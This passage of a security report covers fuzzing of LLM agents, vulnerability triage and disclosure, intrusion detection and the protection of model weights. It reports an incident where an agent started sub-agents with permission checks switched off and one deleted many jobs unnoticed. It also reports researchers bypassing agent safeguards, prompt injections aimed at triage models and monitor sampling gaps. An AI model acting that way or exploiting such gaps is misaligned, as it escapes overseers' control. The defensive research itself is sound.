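*S* is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target. *D* is 1 divided by the number of steps left to the dangerous call. *P* is a penalty for prompts that AgentFuzz has already selected often. A prompt rated 8 that stops two steps short of the call and has a penalty of 0.5 scores 4 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 3.75. The rating dominates the score because *D* can't exceed 1 when at least one step remains. AgentFuzz found 27 vulnerabilities instead of 34 when *D* was its only measure of progress.

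### What AgentFuzz found

Liu and colleagues tested AgentFuzz on 20 open-source agents with web interfaces, including AutoGPT and LangFlow, all running on GPT-4o. The agents contained 828 calls to dangerous functions. AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including code injection and SQL injection, in 14 of the agents and raised no false alarms. The paper's abstract and results table give 23 CVE numbers for these flaws, but another passage gives 27. Testing cost at most $6.90 per agent in model fees.

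LLMSmith, an earlier tool that relies on static analysis to find such flaws, found ten of the same vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair to static analysis, because 16 of the flaws LLMSmith missed involved functions that weren't on its list. With a longer list, it might have caught many of them. AgentFuzz's mutation mattered less than its opening prompts. It still found 25 vulnerabilities without mutation, but only 19 when standard attack prompts replaced its own.

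Liu and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of the known vulnerabilities, but AgentFuzz itself had found nearly all of the vulnerabilities on that list. Their manual review of 83 calls that AgentFuzz had classified as safe gives a better idea of what it missed. One of those calls was vulnerable. At that rate, the agents would contain nine or ten more vulnerabilities, and AgentFuzz would have found about 78% of the total, but one case is too few for a reliable estimate.

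In the missed case, the agent stored the attacker's text during one message and passed it to the dangerous function during the next. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tests for a related flaw that arises when an agent uses several tools in one workflow.

Liu and colleagues confirmed that attackers could exploit all 34 vulnerabilities. In 14 cases, the researchers first had to get around the model's safeguards or the developer's instructions, which they did with simple, known techniques. Some developers had relied on those instructions for security. TaskWeaver, an agent maintained by Microsoft, was vulnerable even though its developers had instructed its model to reject risky requests. Strict checks in code worked better. Four of the 83 manually reviewed calls had such checks, for example accepting only whole numbers, and the researchers considered all four secure.

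*Autonomy Comes with Costs* uses a similar method to find prompts that make an agent consume excessive resources. Its fuzzer, AgentDoS, found vulnerabilities in 16 of 20 agents. There were 36 in total, which have received 15 CVE numbers.

An unrelated tool from 2022, also called AgentFuzz, tests reinforcement-learning systems, which learn to choose actions by trial and error. It doesn't look for prompts that reach dangerous code. Other fuzzers generate prompts to test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

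### Which results are security findings

An August 2026 survey of 125 studies on fuzzing AI systems found that nearly half tested trained models. It covers work from January 2015 to February 2026, so it misses GRIEF and other recent work on inference servers.

| Target | Studies | Common oracles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | 59 | Rules about the output, unexpected changes in the answer |
| Libraries and frameworks | 38 | Comparison of two versions, crashes |
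| Compilers | 14 | Comparison of two versions, crashes |
| Whole systems, such as self-driving software and agents | 13 | Safety rules, whether the task succeeded |
| Models and whole systems together | 1 | |

Across all targets, 44 studies checked results against rules, 35 compared versions or models, 26 watched for crashes and 25 looked for inconsistent behaviour. Some used more than one method. Wrong classifications were the most common failure, reported in 49 studies, while only eight reported security vulnerabilities. The number of studies that found vulnerabilities is probably higher, since some crashes in other studies may also be exploitable.

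A model's wrong answer, like a crash in a library, is a security finding if it lets someone do something they couldn't already do. Most model-level results don't meet that test.

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A typo changes whether two questions match | Accuracy, unless the answer controls access to something |
| A darker photo changes the steering | Safety, and security if an attacker can alter what the camera sees |
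| A quantized model disagrees with the original | Accuracy |
| An input produces NaN | Reliability, and security if a customer can use it to disrupt a shared service |
| A malware detector passes a malicious file | Security, if the altered file still works |
| A prompt makes an agent run the user's code | Security, if the user shouldn't be able to run code there |

The malware example comes from DeepXplore, which tested malware detectors for Android apps and PDF files as well as steering models. An attacker who submits malware chooses the file and benefits directly from a wrong answer, whereas someone who mistypes "medicine" usually gains nothing.

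The two kinds of problem also need different fixes. Retraining may make a model less sensitive to typos, but other changes to the input can still cause errors. An agent's developer can remove the call to eval or restrict what reaches it, and that protection holds whatever the model writes.

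## From a crash to a deployed fix

A fuzzer saves the inputs that made a program fail. Someone still has to work out which bugs those inputs expose, fix the bugs and deploy the fixes. Now that language models can find bugs in large numbers, this later work limits how quickly software becomes safer.

### Many crashes, few bugs

A fuzzer can hit the same bug thousands of times, so the first step is to remove duplicate crashes. Developers usually find them by comparing stack traces, which list the functions that were running when the program failed. Here is an invented example with six crashes in a model loader.

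| Crash | Error | Functions running, innermost first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write past a buffer | memcpy, copy_tensor, load_model |
| B | Write past a buffer | memcpy, copy_tensor, load_model |
| C | Write past a buffer | memmove, copy_tensor, load_model |
| D | Read past a buffer | read_text, read_metadata, load_model |
| E | Read past a buffer | read_text, read_tensor_info, load_model |
| F | Use of freed memory | test_one |

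Yegorov and colleagues sort crashes with a toolset called Casr. It removes standard library, fuzzer and sanitizer functions from each trace, then treats crashes as duplicates if the remaining traces are identical. Here, removing the memory-copying library functions memcpy and memmove makes A, B and C identical, leaving four distinct crashes out of six.

Casr then groups similar traces, giving weight to shared functions near the point of failure. It measures the distance between two groups by their least similar members, so one crash that resembles both can't join two unrelated groups. Casr would probably group D and E together. A developer reading the code might find that read_text uses a length stored in the file without checking it, in which case one repair fixes both. Crash F happened in the harness, which freed memory too early. The six crashes therefore come from two bugs in the loader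 and one in the harness.

Grouping can also hide a bug, because two faults in copy_tensor could produce identical traces. After a repair, the developer should rerun every saved file in the group.

### From one crash to an installed patch

The next step is minimisation. A tool deletes part of the crashing file, runs the program again and keeps the deletion if the same crash occurs. It starts with large pieces and moves to smaller ones. For a format like GGUF, it also has to correct the counts and lengths after each deletion. The remaining file often reveals the cause, such as a single false length.

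The developer then reproduces the crash on a clean build without the fuzzer and notes the version, the settings and, for GPU code, the hardware and driver. It is also worth sending the input the way an attacker would, for example by uploading the file to a test server. If an earlier check rejects the file, the bug still needs fixing but is less urgent.

Casr rates each crash as exploitable, probably exploitable or not exploitable. But a crash report doesn't show who can reach the faulty code, so maintainers often disagree with outside ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares ratings of flaws that Anthropic's Claude models found in open-source software. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Outside security firms agreed with Claude more often, giving the same rating in 88% of 1,868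 cases, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. However, they confirmed only 170 of the 302 flaws that Claude had rated critical.

An outsider who finds a flaw normally reports it privately and agrees to wait before publishing. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Anthropic's policy allows 90 days, with provision for 14-day extensions and a 45-day wait after a patch to give users time to install it.

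The patch should come with a regression test that runs the minimised input after every later change. The test should require the correct result, such as clearly rejecting the file, because a program can stop crashing and still accept bad data. Developers should also search for copies of the mistake, which would have helped with ShadowMQ.

A patch protects a server only once someone installs it. A fix to FlatBuffers, the library behind the two PyTorch bugs that Yegorov and colleagues reported, has to go into PyTorch, then into the operator's container image, and then onto every server. The operator can try the new image on a few servers first, and should finish by checking which version each server is running.

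### Fuzzing every code change

Continuous fuzzing repeats this work automatically as the code changes. Yegorov and colleagues run theirs from GitLab, a service that stores code and runs tests on it. A trigger, such as a code change, makes GitLab build the project in a container and run all the fuzzing harnesses in parallel. The system saves the sorted crashes, the coverage and the corpus. It also removes redundant inputs from the corpus before and after fuzzing, so the next run starts faster.

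Developers won't wait a day for a fuzzer to test each change, so a sensible compromise is to fuzz each change for about ten minutes, starting from the saved corpus, and run longer campaigns overnight. When a crash first appears after a change, that change is the likely cause, and its author probably still remembers the code. This works only if a harness reaches the new code. One of llama.cpp's harnesses ran continuously without ever entering the GGUF parser, so the system should also report changed lines that no input has run.

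### When a campaign finds nothing

A campaign without crashes may mean that the code is sound, or that the fuzzer has stopped reaching anything new. The Good–Turing estimate helps to judge how much is left to discover. Suppose the fuzzer records one behaviour for each input, such as the path it takes through the program. After *n* inputs, let *f*₁ be the number of behaviours that occurred exactly once. Then

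chance that the next input reveals something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

To see why, pick one of the *n* inputs at random and imagine that it came last. It would have revealed something new only if no other input had shown the same behaviour, which is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs. Its chance of revealing something new is therefore *f*₁/*n*, and the next input's chance is nearly the same.

With 50 such behaviours in 10 million inputs, the chance is 50 / 10,000,000, or 5 in a million. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would find something new about every 200 seconds, so the campaign is probably worth continuing.

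The estimate assumes that every input is an independent draw from the same random process. Coverage-guided fuzzers break this assumption because they mutate the inputs they keep, so one discovery can lead to many more. If behaviours are defined so that one input can show several, as with branches, *f*₁ / *n* instead estimates the average number of new behaviours per input.

New behaviour usually isn't a bug, so crashes need a separate calculation. If *n* independent inputs cause no crash, the true crash rate is below about 3 / *n* with 95% confidence, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no crashes. After 10 million inputs without a crash, the upper limit is about 3 in 10 million. Testing that many takes less than three hours at 1,000 inputs a second, and the code could still contain a bug that the fuzzer would hit about once an hour.

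Even a much longer run tests only the code the harness reaches and finds only the failures the oracle can detect. Attackers can also read the code and build a file that breaks it, rather than choosing inputs at random.

### CERT Polska's automated campaigns

CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes fuzzlab, a research system in which language models do much of the preparation and triage. A campaign runs for ten cycles by default. Static analysis and conventional machine learning rank the project's functions by how likely they are to contain bugs, and a language model writes harnesses for the riskiest. If a harness fails to compile or soon stops reaching new code, the model receives the error messages or coverage record and tries again.

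An ordinary fuzzer such as libFuzzer or AFL++ runs the harnesses, and fuzzlab gives more time to those that keep finding new paths. It then removes crashes with familiar stack traces, uses the model to judge whether each remaining crash comes from the library or the harness, groups crashes with the same cause and drafts reports for the developers. The model also checks for problems such as a sudden drop in coverage. Ordinary Python code decides when to call the model and when to end a campaign, based partly on an estimate of how much more code the fuzzer could reach.

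| 21 April to 12 May 2026 | Count |
|---|---|
| Projects tested | 50 |
| Projects with at least one crash | 38 |
| Crashes before triage | Over 100,000 |
| Unique crashes | 696 |
| Classified as real bugs | 550 |
| Classified as false alarms | 141 |

The last two rows don't account for five of the unique crashes. Duplicates made up more than 99% of the original crashes, and about a fifth of the unique ones were false alarms. The language model apparently classified the crashes, and CERT Polska doesn't report how many of the 550 bugs have been confirmed by developers.

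Two of the published findings were serious. The hypervisor VirtualBox logged a warning about an invalid memory setting and then used the setting anyway, which could let an attacker escape to the host. In ModSecurity, a filter that protects web servers, one request with an empty parameter could stop a server process. The same mistake was in three files, probably because someone had copied the code.

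These results show that the system can run large campaigns and find real flaws. CERT Polska suggests that it also shortens the work considerably, which is plausible, but the article doesn't compare it with people doing the same job. The evidence for the ranking of functions is also incomplete. The ranking's overall accuracy score is 0.981 out of 1, but CERT Polska notes that this score doesn't measure how many of the top-ranked functions, where the fuzzer spends its time, contain bugs.

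### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Anthropic's dashboard gives the clearest public figures on the gap between discovery and repair. These are from 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
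| Patched | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, which may contain false alarms.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical of the programme. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger behind the dashboard, 15 more than in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, which covers the review, reports that Anthropic had not answered a request for comment by publication.

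The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that the 629 patched findings include the 217. Anthropic counts a patch even if the maintainer never replied to the report. Many of the reports were also recent, since VulnCheck counted only 2,096 reported but unfixed findings in September. Still, maintainers had patched only about 12% of what they had received.

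VulnCheck also questions Anthropic's figure of 94.2% for valid findings, because the ledger marks over 1,600 entries as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers decline to fix as valid. The percentage is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the bugs exist, but a poor guide to how many new repairs they require. It also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed.

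Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. In October it began offering maintainers a free scanner, OSS Scanner, which sends them reports without human review. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version. They judged 85 valid for disclosure and 11 real but already known or duplicates, and rejected one.

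The results were less impressive for the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) describes receiving 45 reported vulnerabilities at once, 44 of which the scanner had rated low.

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. The team dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems within two weeks, which is quick for a small project but took most of its attention. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that curl had already begun handling low- and medium-severity flaws in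 public because of the volume of reports. Anyone can now help assess these flaws, but attackers can also read about them.

Repair is easier for an organisation with staff who know the code. The Indian Express article *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the help of an Anthropic model. A company that fuzzes an open-source inference engine could help its maintainers by sending tested patches with its crash reports.

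### Unread reports and silent fixes in AI projects

Fast-growing AI projects don't always handle vulnerability reports well. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz sent seven Ollama vulnerabilities to Huntr, a platform for reporting flaws, and several reports went unassessed for months. Some fixes were incomplete or unannounced. One flaw let an attacker steal a user's access token, because Ollama forwarded the token when a model registry redirected its request to another address. They reported this flaw in December 2024, but while the report was pending, another company's AI tool produced the same demonstration, and the CVE went to that company's fix.

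Silent fixes can leave operators exposed. Security scanners that match installed versions against CVEs would have missed Ollama's memory leak until it received its CVE entry, months after the fix. Meanwhile, an attacker could have compared the old and new code to find the flaw. Operators of these programs should follow new releases as well as advisories.

### How soon attackers use a published flaw

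Attackers can exploit a flaw within days of its disclosure. Sysdig saw the first attack on LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw 36 hours after the advisory. Kutscher reports a more alarming average time to exploitation, minus seven days across all kinds of software, but such an average can include only flaws that attackers exploited.

Most published flaws are never exploited, as far as anyone knows. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. That share could rise, since many of those CVEs are only months old, and it could be different for inference servers, since most of the CVEs aren't in AI software. The few recorded cases don't establish a typical delay before exploitation for AI software, but they suggest that a flaw in an exposed gateway needs a response within hours if anyone can exploit it without a login.

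### While the patch is pending

The quickest protection is to restrict access to the faulty code. An operator can require a login, accept connections only from known addresses or switch off the affected feature. For Ollama's memory leak, blocking model uploads from outside would have stopped the published attack.

Removing unnecessary access also protects against flaws nobody has found yet. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an example in OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access. Clients could reach about 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before logging in, even though the feature was off by default. OpenSSH's developers changed this after Anthropic reported it.

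Engineers can also use the minimised crash input to write a detection rule. The rule should describe the condition that triggers the bug, because a rule that matches only that exact file would miss a copy with one byte changed. For a model file that overstates a tensor's size, the rule would raise an alert when the declared size exceeds the data in the file. Engineers can test the rule on the fuzzing corpus, where it should match variants of the crashing file and ignore valid models.

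This is harder when valid requests cause a crash only in combination, as in SGLang's adapter bug. No single request looks suspicious, so the operator may have to limit how many adapters customers can use at once until the patch arrives.

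## Detecting intruders and the theft of model weights

An intruder inside an AI cluster leaves traces in several logs, but thousands of legitimate jobs leave similar traces. As a result, even an accurate detection rule can produce a hundred false alerts for each real one. Defenders of model weights have an unusual advantage because the files are so large that moving them takes time.

### What each log can reveal

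No single source of telemetry covers a whole intrusion, so security teams collect several.

| Source | What it records | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system and cloud control plane | Logins, new keys, requests to read secrets or create machines | A stolen key in use from a new address | Activity inside a machine |
| Kubernetes audit log | Requests to the cluster's control plane and the account behind each | A job that lists the cluster's secrets or starts a privileged pod | Commands inside a container |
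| Host sensors | Programs starting, files opening, network connections | A dataset loader that starts a shell | Most activity on the GPU |
| Network flows | Addresses, times and number of bytes | A server that sends far more data than usual | The content |
| Storage logs | Which account read or wrote which file | A new reader of the weights | What the reader did next |
| Inference logs | The account, time and length of each request, sometimes its text | A stolen API key, or systematic copying of the model | Use of a stolen model elsewhere |

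Host sensors on Linux often use eBPF, a feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and won't touch memory it shouldn't. The sensor then attaches its programs to events such as opening a file or making a network connection. If a dataset loader starts a shell, an eBPF program runs and sends the sensor the shell's name, parent process and container. Containers share the host's kernel, so one sensor can watch every container on a node.

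Telemetry is useful only if someone examines it. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar discusses incidents in Anthropic's model evaluations, the earliest of which happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Sampling also leaves gaps. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, reports that Anthropic's monitors examine 25% of the significant tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal API traffic that involves tools. If the sampling is random, the monitors have an 18% chance of examining at least one request from a 100-request incident in the second group, and an 86% chance for a 1,000-request incident. They must then also recognise the request as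 suspicious.

### Why research clusters are hard to watch

On a cluster that only serves models, the same few programs run all day, so a new one stands out. An intruder on a research cluster could install unfamiliar packages, start thousands of processes at midnight and copy terabytes between storage systems without looking unusual, because legitimate users do the same things.

AI agents make it harder to tell what is normal. In one case in the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's AI use or these agents, and learned of the agents only because the jobs disappeared. The company believes the agent that deleted the jobs was trying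 to delete only its own, but has no record to confirm this.

Performance requirements limit how much a sensor can record. In a large training run, machines repeatedly wait for each other's results, so a sensor that slows one node can delay hundreds of others. Operators may therefore record less detail on training nodes and rely more on storage and network logs.

Host sensors also reveal little about the GPU. A sensor can record that a program opened the GPU device and sent requests to the driver, but it normally can't inspect GPU memory or follow what a GPU kernel does. Many clusters also let network cards read GPU memory directly, bypassing the parts of the operating-system kernel where sensors usually attach. Network switches can still count the bytes transferred.

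One way to cope is to write different rules for different kinds of job. An interactive research session needs much more freedom than a job that converts datasets between formats.

### A rule for data-processing jobs

Data-processing jobs are a good place for strict rules because they open files from strangers and seldom need new credentials. Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, recommends watching the Kubernetes audit log for several kinds of request. One asks for a token for a service account, the identity that Kubernetes gives to a program. Another asks what the caller has permission to do, and others read stored secrets. A complete rule could look like this in simplified notation:

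```
name:      Data-processing job requests cluster credentials
source:    Kubernetes audit log, including refused requests

match:     account is a service account in "data-processing"
           AND the request is one of:
             A. create serviceaccounts/token     # get a token
             B. create selfsubjectrulesreviews   # list my permissions
             C. get, list or watch secrets       # read credentials
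except:    a "get" of one secret on the job's approved list

group:     matches from one pod within 10 minutes = one alert
severity:  medium for one kind of request (A, B or C)
           high for two or more kinds
attach:    pod, container image, input file, and the pod's
           host-sensor events from the past 15 minutes
action:    if high, cut the pod's network access and call
           the analyst on duty
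```

Suppose a conversion job starts by reading the storage key it needs, which triggers no alert because the key is on the approved list. The job then opens a malicious dataset, and code hidden in the dataset checks the permissions of the job's account and lists all the secrets the account can reach. These are requests of types B and C, so the analyst receives one high-severity alert that names the dataset. The rule covers these requests even when they are refused, because a conversion job has no reason to make them.

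The rule misses two cases, each of which needs a separate rule. A container usually holds a token for its own service account in a file, and reading that file sends no request to the control plane, so only a host sensor would record it. An intruder who takes over the whole node can also use the node's identity, which the rule does not cover.

Kubernetes lets operators choose which requests to log, so the team has to check that the log includes these three requests. For secrets, the log should record who made the request but not the response, which could contain passwords. A simple test is to run a harmless pod that makes each request once and check whether the alerts arrive.

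### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a cluster produces 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A rule catches 90% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of the others. That sounds very accurate, but harmless events are a million times more common:

true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 9,999,990 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alerts come from malicious events. Suppose the team requires a second, independent signal before it calls an analyst, and this signal appears for 80% of malicious events and 1% of harmless ones.

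| | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After the first signal | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After both signals | About 7 | About 10 | 42% |

The second signal is much less precise than the first, but it removes 99% of the false alerts, along with about two of the nine true ones. That loss hardly matters if all ten events belong to the same intrusion, since seven alerts are more than enough to detect it. If they are ten separate intrusions, the team now misses three.

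The calculation holds only if the signals are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Signals on a research cluster often aren't independent. If one signal is a node running a program for the first time and the other is the node contacting an address for the first time, a new research project can easily trigger both. If half of the first signal's false alarms also trigger the second, about 500 false alerts remain and only 1.4% of alerts are real.

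In security work, correlation means linking events that share an account, a machine or some other detail. It works best with signals that have different innocent causes. Elastic suggests pairing host-sensor records of a program collecting credentials with audit records of someone using them. A backup program might read a credentials file, and an engineer might log in from a hotel, but the two events seldom involve the same key within a day.

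### Triage by language models

A language model can gather the records around an alert, explain what probably happened and recommend what to do. Elastic reports that its security team used AI agents to cut triage from 30 minutes to under three. At 30 minutes each, the 1,009 alerts in the example would take about 505 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. At three minutes each, six or seven people could handle them. Requiring the second signal saves even more time, because one person could triage the 17 remaining alerts in about nine hours, even at 30 minutes each. Elastic's figure doesn't measure how often a model dismisses a real intrusion.

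In the calculation above, a model's verdict is another signal with its own catch rate and false alarm rate. It helps most when the model looks up information that wasn't in the alert, such as who owns the job or whether its code changed that day. A model that only rereads the original alert is likely to repeat the rule's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble with alarms about software bugs until they gave the model narrower checks.

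Models can still recognize a pattern that separate rules would split across many alerts. Hugging Face first noticed its intruder this way in July 2026, according to Elastic. Anthropic uses models in stages to monitor its internal AI traffic. A second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to review, according to ai.rud.is. A staff member of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking this system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

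Attackers can also hide instructions to the triage model in file names or commands, such as an instruction to treat the activity as an approved test. The model should therefore have read-only access to the logs, and a person should check a sample of the alerts it dismisses.

### Decoy credentials and fake weights

A decoy credential is a key or password that no program or employee needs. It avoids most of the base-rate problem because harmless activity almost never involves using it. Exceptions, such as a scan by the company's own security team, might cause one false alarm a month instead of 1,000 a day.

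The weakness is that an intruder may never touch the decoy. Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of trying any one decoy, and the team plants five. If the chances are independent, the probability that the intruder tries at least one is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

In practice, decoys won't be fully independent, since an intruder who suspects one will probably avoid the others. Good places for them are where intruders search first, such as configuration files, shell histories and the cloud's store of secrets. A decoy key should look real but belong to an account with no permissions, so that trying it raises an alert without giving the intruder any access.

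GreyNoise's decoy Ollama servers were open to the internet, where a single probe means very little, but even one use of a decoy inside the network suggests that someone has already got in.

Decoys also work for model weights. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 included fake weights among the decoys it would install and monitor. A convincing fake would need a plausible name, size and location, and the operator would have to exclude it from backups and other automatic jobs that read every file.

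### An intrusion in 69 minutes

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), Sysdig's original report, reconstructs an intrusion on 10 May 2026. The intrusion began at a marimo notebook that was open to the internet and had a known vulnerability. Marimo is a program for writing and running Python in a browser.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | The attacker connects to the notebook's terminal |
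| 18:24:14 | The attacker starts searching files and settings for credentials |
| 19:26:31 | First use of a stolen cloud key |
| 19:26:52 | First request for an SSH key from the cloud's store of secrets |
| 19:30:30 | First login to a bastion, a server that gives access to an internal network |
| 19:32:23 | Last recorded command, which copies tables from an internal database |

Clark gives the total as under an hour, but these times are almost 69 minutes apart. Either way, most of the time passed between the attacker stealing the cloud key and first using it. After that first use, the rest of the attack took less than six minutes, including 113 seconds on the bastion to copy the database.

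Clark concludes that a language model was choosing the commands as it went. One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". The commands printed separators between results and cut off long output, which would help a program reading the results to decide on the next step. The attacker also tried to copy a table called "credential", though there was no apparent evidence of which application used the database. Any one of these signs could come from a person or an ordinary script, but together they are good evidence that a model was choosing the commands. A person may still have chosen the target and started the attack.

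The attacker also avoided a common kind of rule, which counts requests from each internet address. Twelve requests for the SSH key came from 11 addresses within 22 seconds, so no address made more than two. A rule that grouped requests by key would have found one key in use from 11 addresses at once, which is very suspicious.

An analyst with a queue of alerts can't reliably respond within six minutes, so some containment has to be automatic, such as suspending a key when it appears in several networks at once. Because of the base rates, automatic suspension based on the two combined signals from the example would interrupt about ten legitimate jobs a day. The use of a decoy credential is a better trigger because it would cause far fewer interruptions. It also helps if the automatic actions are easy to undo.

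The owner had a better opportunity to respond in the earlier hour. If the host sensor had raised an alert when the notebook began searching for credentials, the owner could have replaced the cloud keys before the attacker used them. A rule linking the search to the later use of the key would have needed a time window of more than an hour, because a ten-minute window would have missed the connection.

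### Who reads the weights

A thief has to read model weights to steal them, but many legitimate programs read them too. An inference server loads the weights when it starts. Training jobs read checkpoints to resume after a failure, and other jobs test the model or convert it to another number format. Researchers may need direct access to study how the model works. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers have sometimes kept weights on their own laptops.

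The most useful storage rules check whether each read of the weights has a known reason. If 20 new inference servers start, the log should show 20 full reads by the account those servers use. A 21st read, or a read by an account that has never loaded the model, should trigger an alert. So should a large write soon afterwards to storage outside the company's control. These rules are practical only if the company keeps the weights in a few places, because a forgotten copy may have no logging.

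Insiders are harder to detect because their access is legitimate. A common safeguard is two-party authorisation, in which a second employee has to approve access to the weights. An attacker then needs more than one stolen account, but the second employee may approve requests out of habit. It is better to let most researchers run experiments through a program that never gives them the weights.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

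Limiting the rate of egress can slow the theft of model weights, because the time needed is the file size divided by the rate. At 10 megabytes per second, copying one terabyte (10¹² bytes) takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Outgoing rate | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 12 days |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days |

Whether this is slow enough depends on how soon someone notices the theft. Within Kutscher's median of 14 days before detection, a thief could send the file at 1 MB/s but not at 100 kB/s. Within the 122 days for espionage, even the lowest rate in the table would be enough to send it. A limit therefore needs an alarm as well. A steady 100 kB/s is 8.6 gigabytes a day, which should stand out on a system that normally sends very little.

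Attackers can shorten these times. If they compress the weights to a tenth of their size, 116 days becomes 12. If the limit applies to each machine separately, 100 compromised machines sending 100 kB/s each can together send 10 MB/s and move the terabyte out in 28 hours, so the limit has to apply to the combined traffic on all outbound routes.

Inference creates another difficulty because a busy service has to send a lot of data. At about four bytes per token, 100 kB/s is enough for 25,000 tokens of plain text a second, which may be too little for a large public chatbot. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose removing a model's private reasoning before its replies leave the protected area, along with other ways to reduce traffic. They want hardware to enforce the limit, so it still holds if an intruder controls the software. Their approach assumes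 the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

Anthropic announced "preliminary" egress limits in May 2025. It hoped eventually to make them low enough that a thief who had compromised much of its network would still have great difficulty stealing model weights before being detected. To set the limits, Anthropic also had to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which helped its security team in other ways.

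Experts disagree about how well these limits work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 specialists. Some considered output limits extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports limits on storage and research systems, where little data needs to leave. The case is weaker for a public inference service, unless replies leave by a separate route that carries only text.

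Egress limits do nothing against someone who carries out a disk, or an intruder who runs the model on the company's own GPUs.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also defines five security levels, which AI companies and policymakers now use as a common scale. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarizes it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which reports 38 distinct ways to attack the weights.

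| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals, but not insiders | Weights on a limited number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, multi-party approval, decoys |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
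| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted outside a protected part of the processor, so even the machine's administrator can't read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was a good next step. They disagreed more about the higher security levels and about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights couldn't be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

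RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Its March 2026 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, plans for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and budgets of up to $1 billion. It puts weights in enclaves with no connection to outside networks. Moving more data out of an enclave than its limit allows would require encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues also find that current AI chips fall short. For example, the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the CPU, and commercial designs don't aim to protect against physical attacks.

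*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, July 2026) applies RAND's earlier approach to the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. It sets out five similar levels and identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge. Size does not protect this kind of secret, because someone can reveal an important idea in a short conversation.

### What the laboratories say they do

Most large developers have made some promise about securing their model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds such promises in the policies of 11 companies, but they are weak evidence of how well the protection works.

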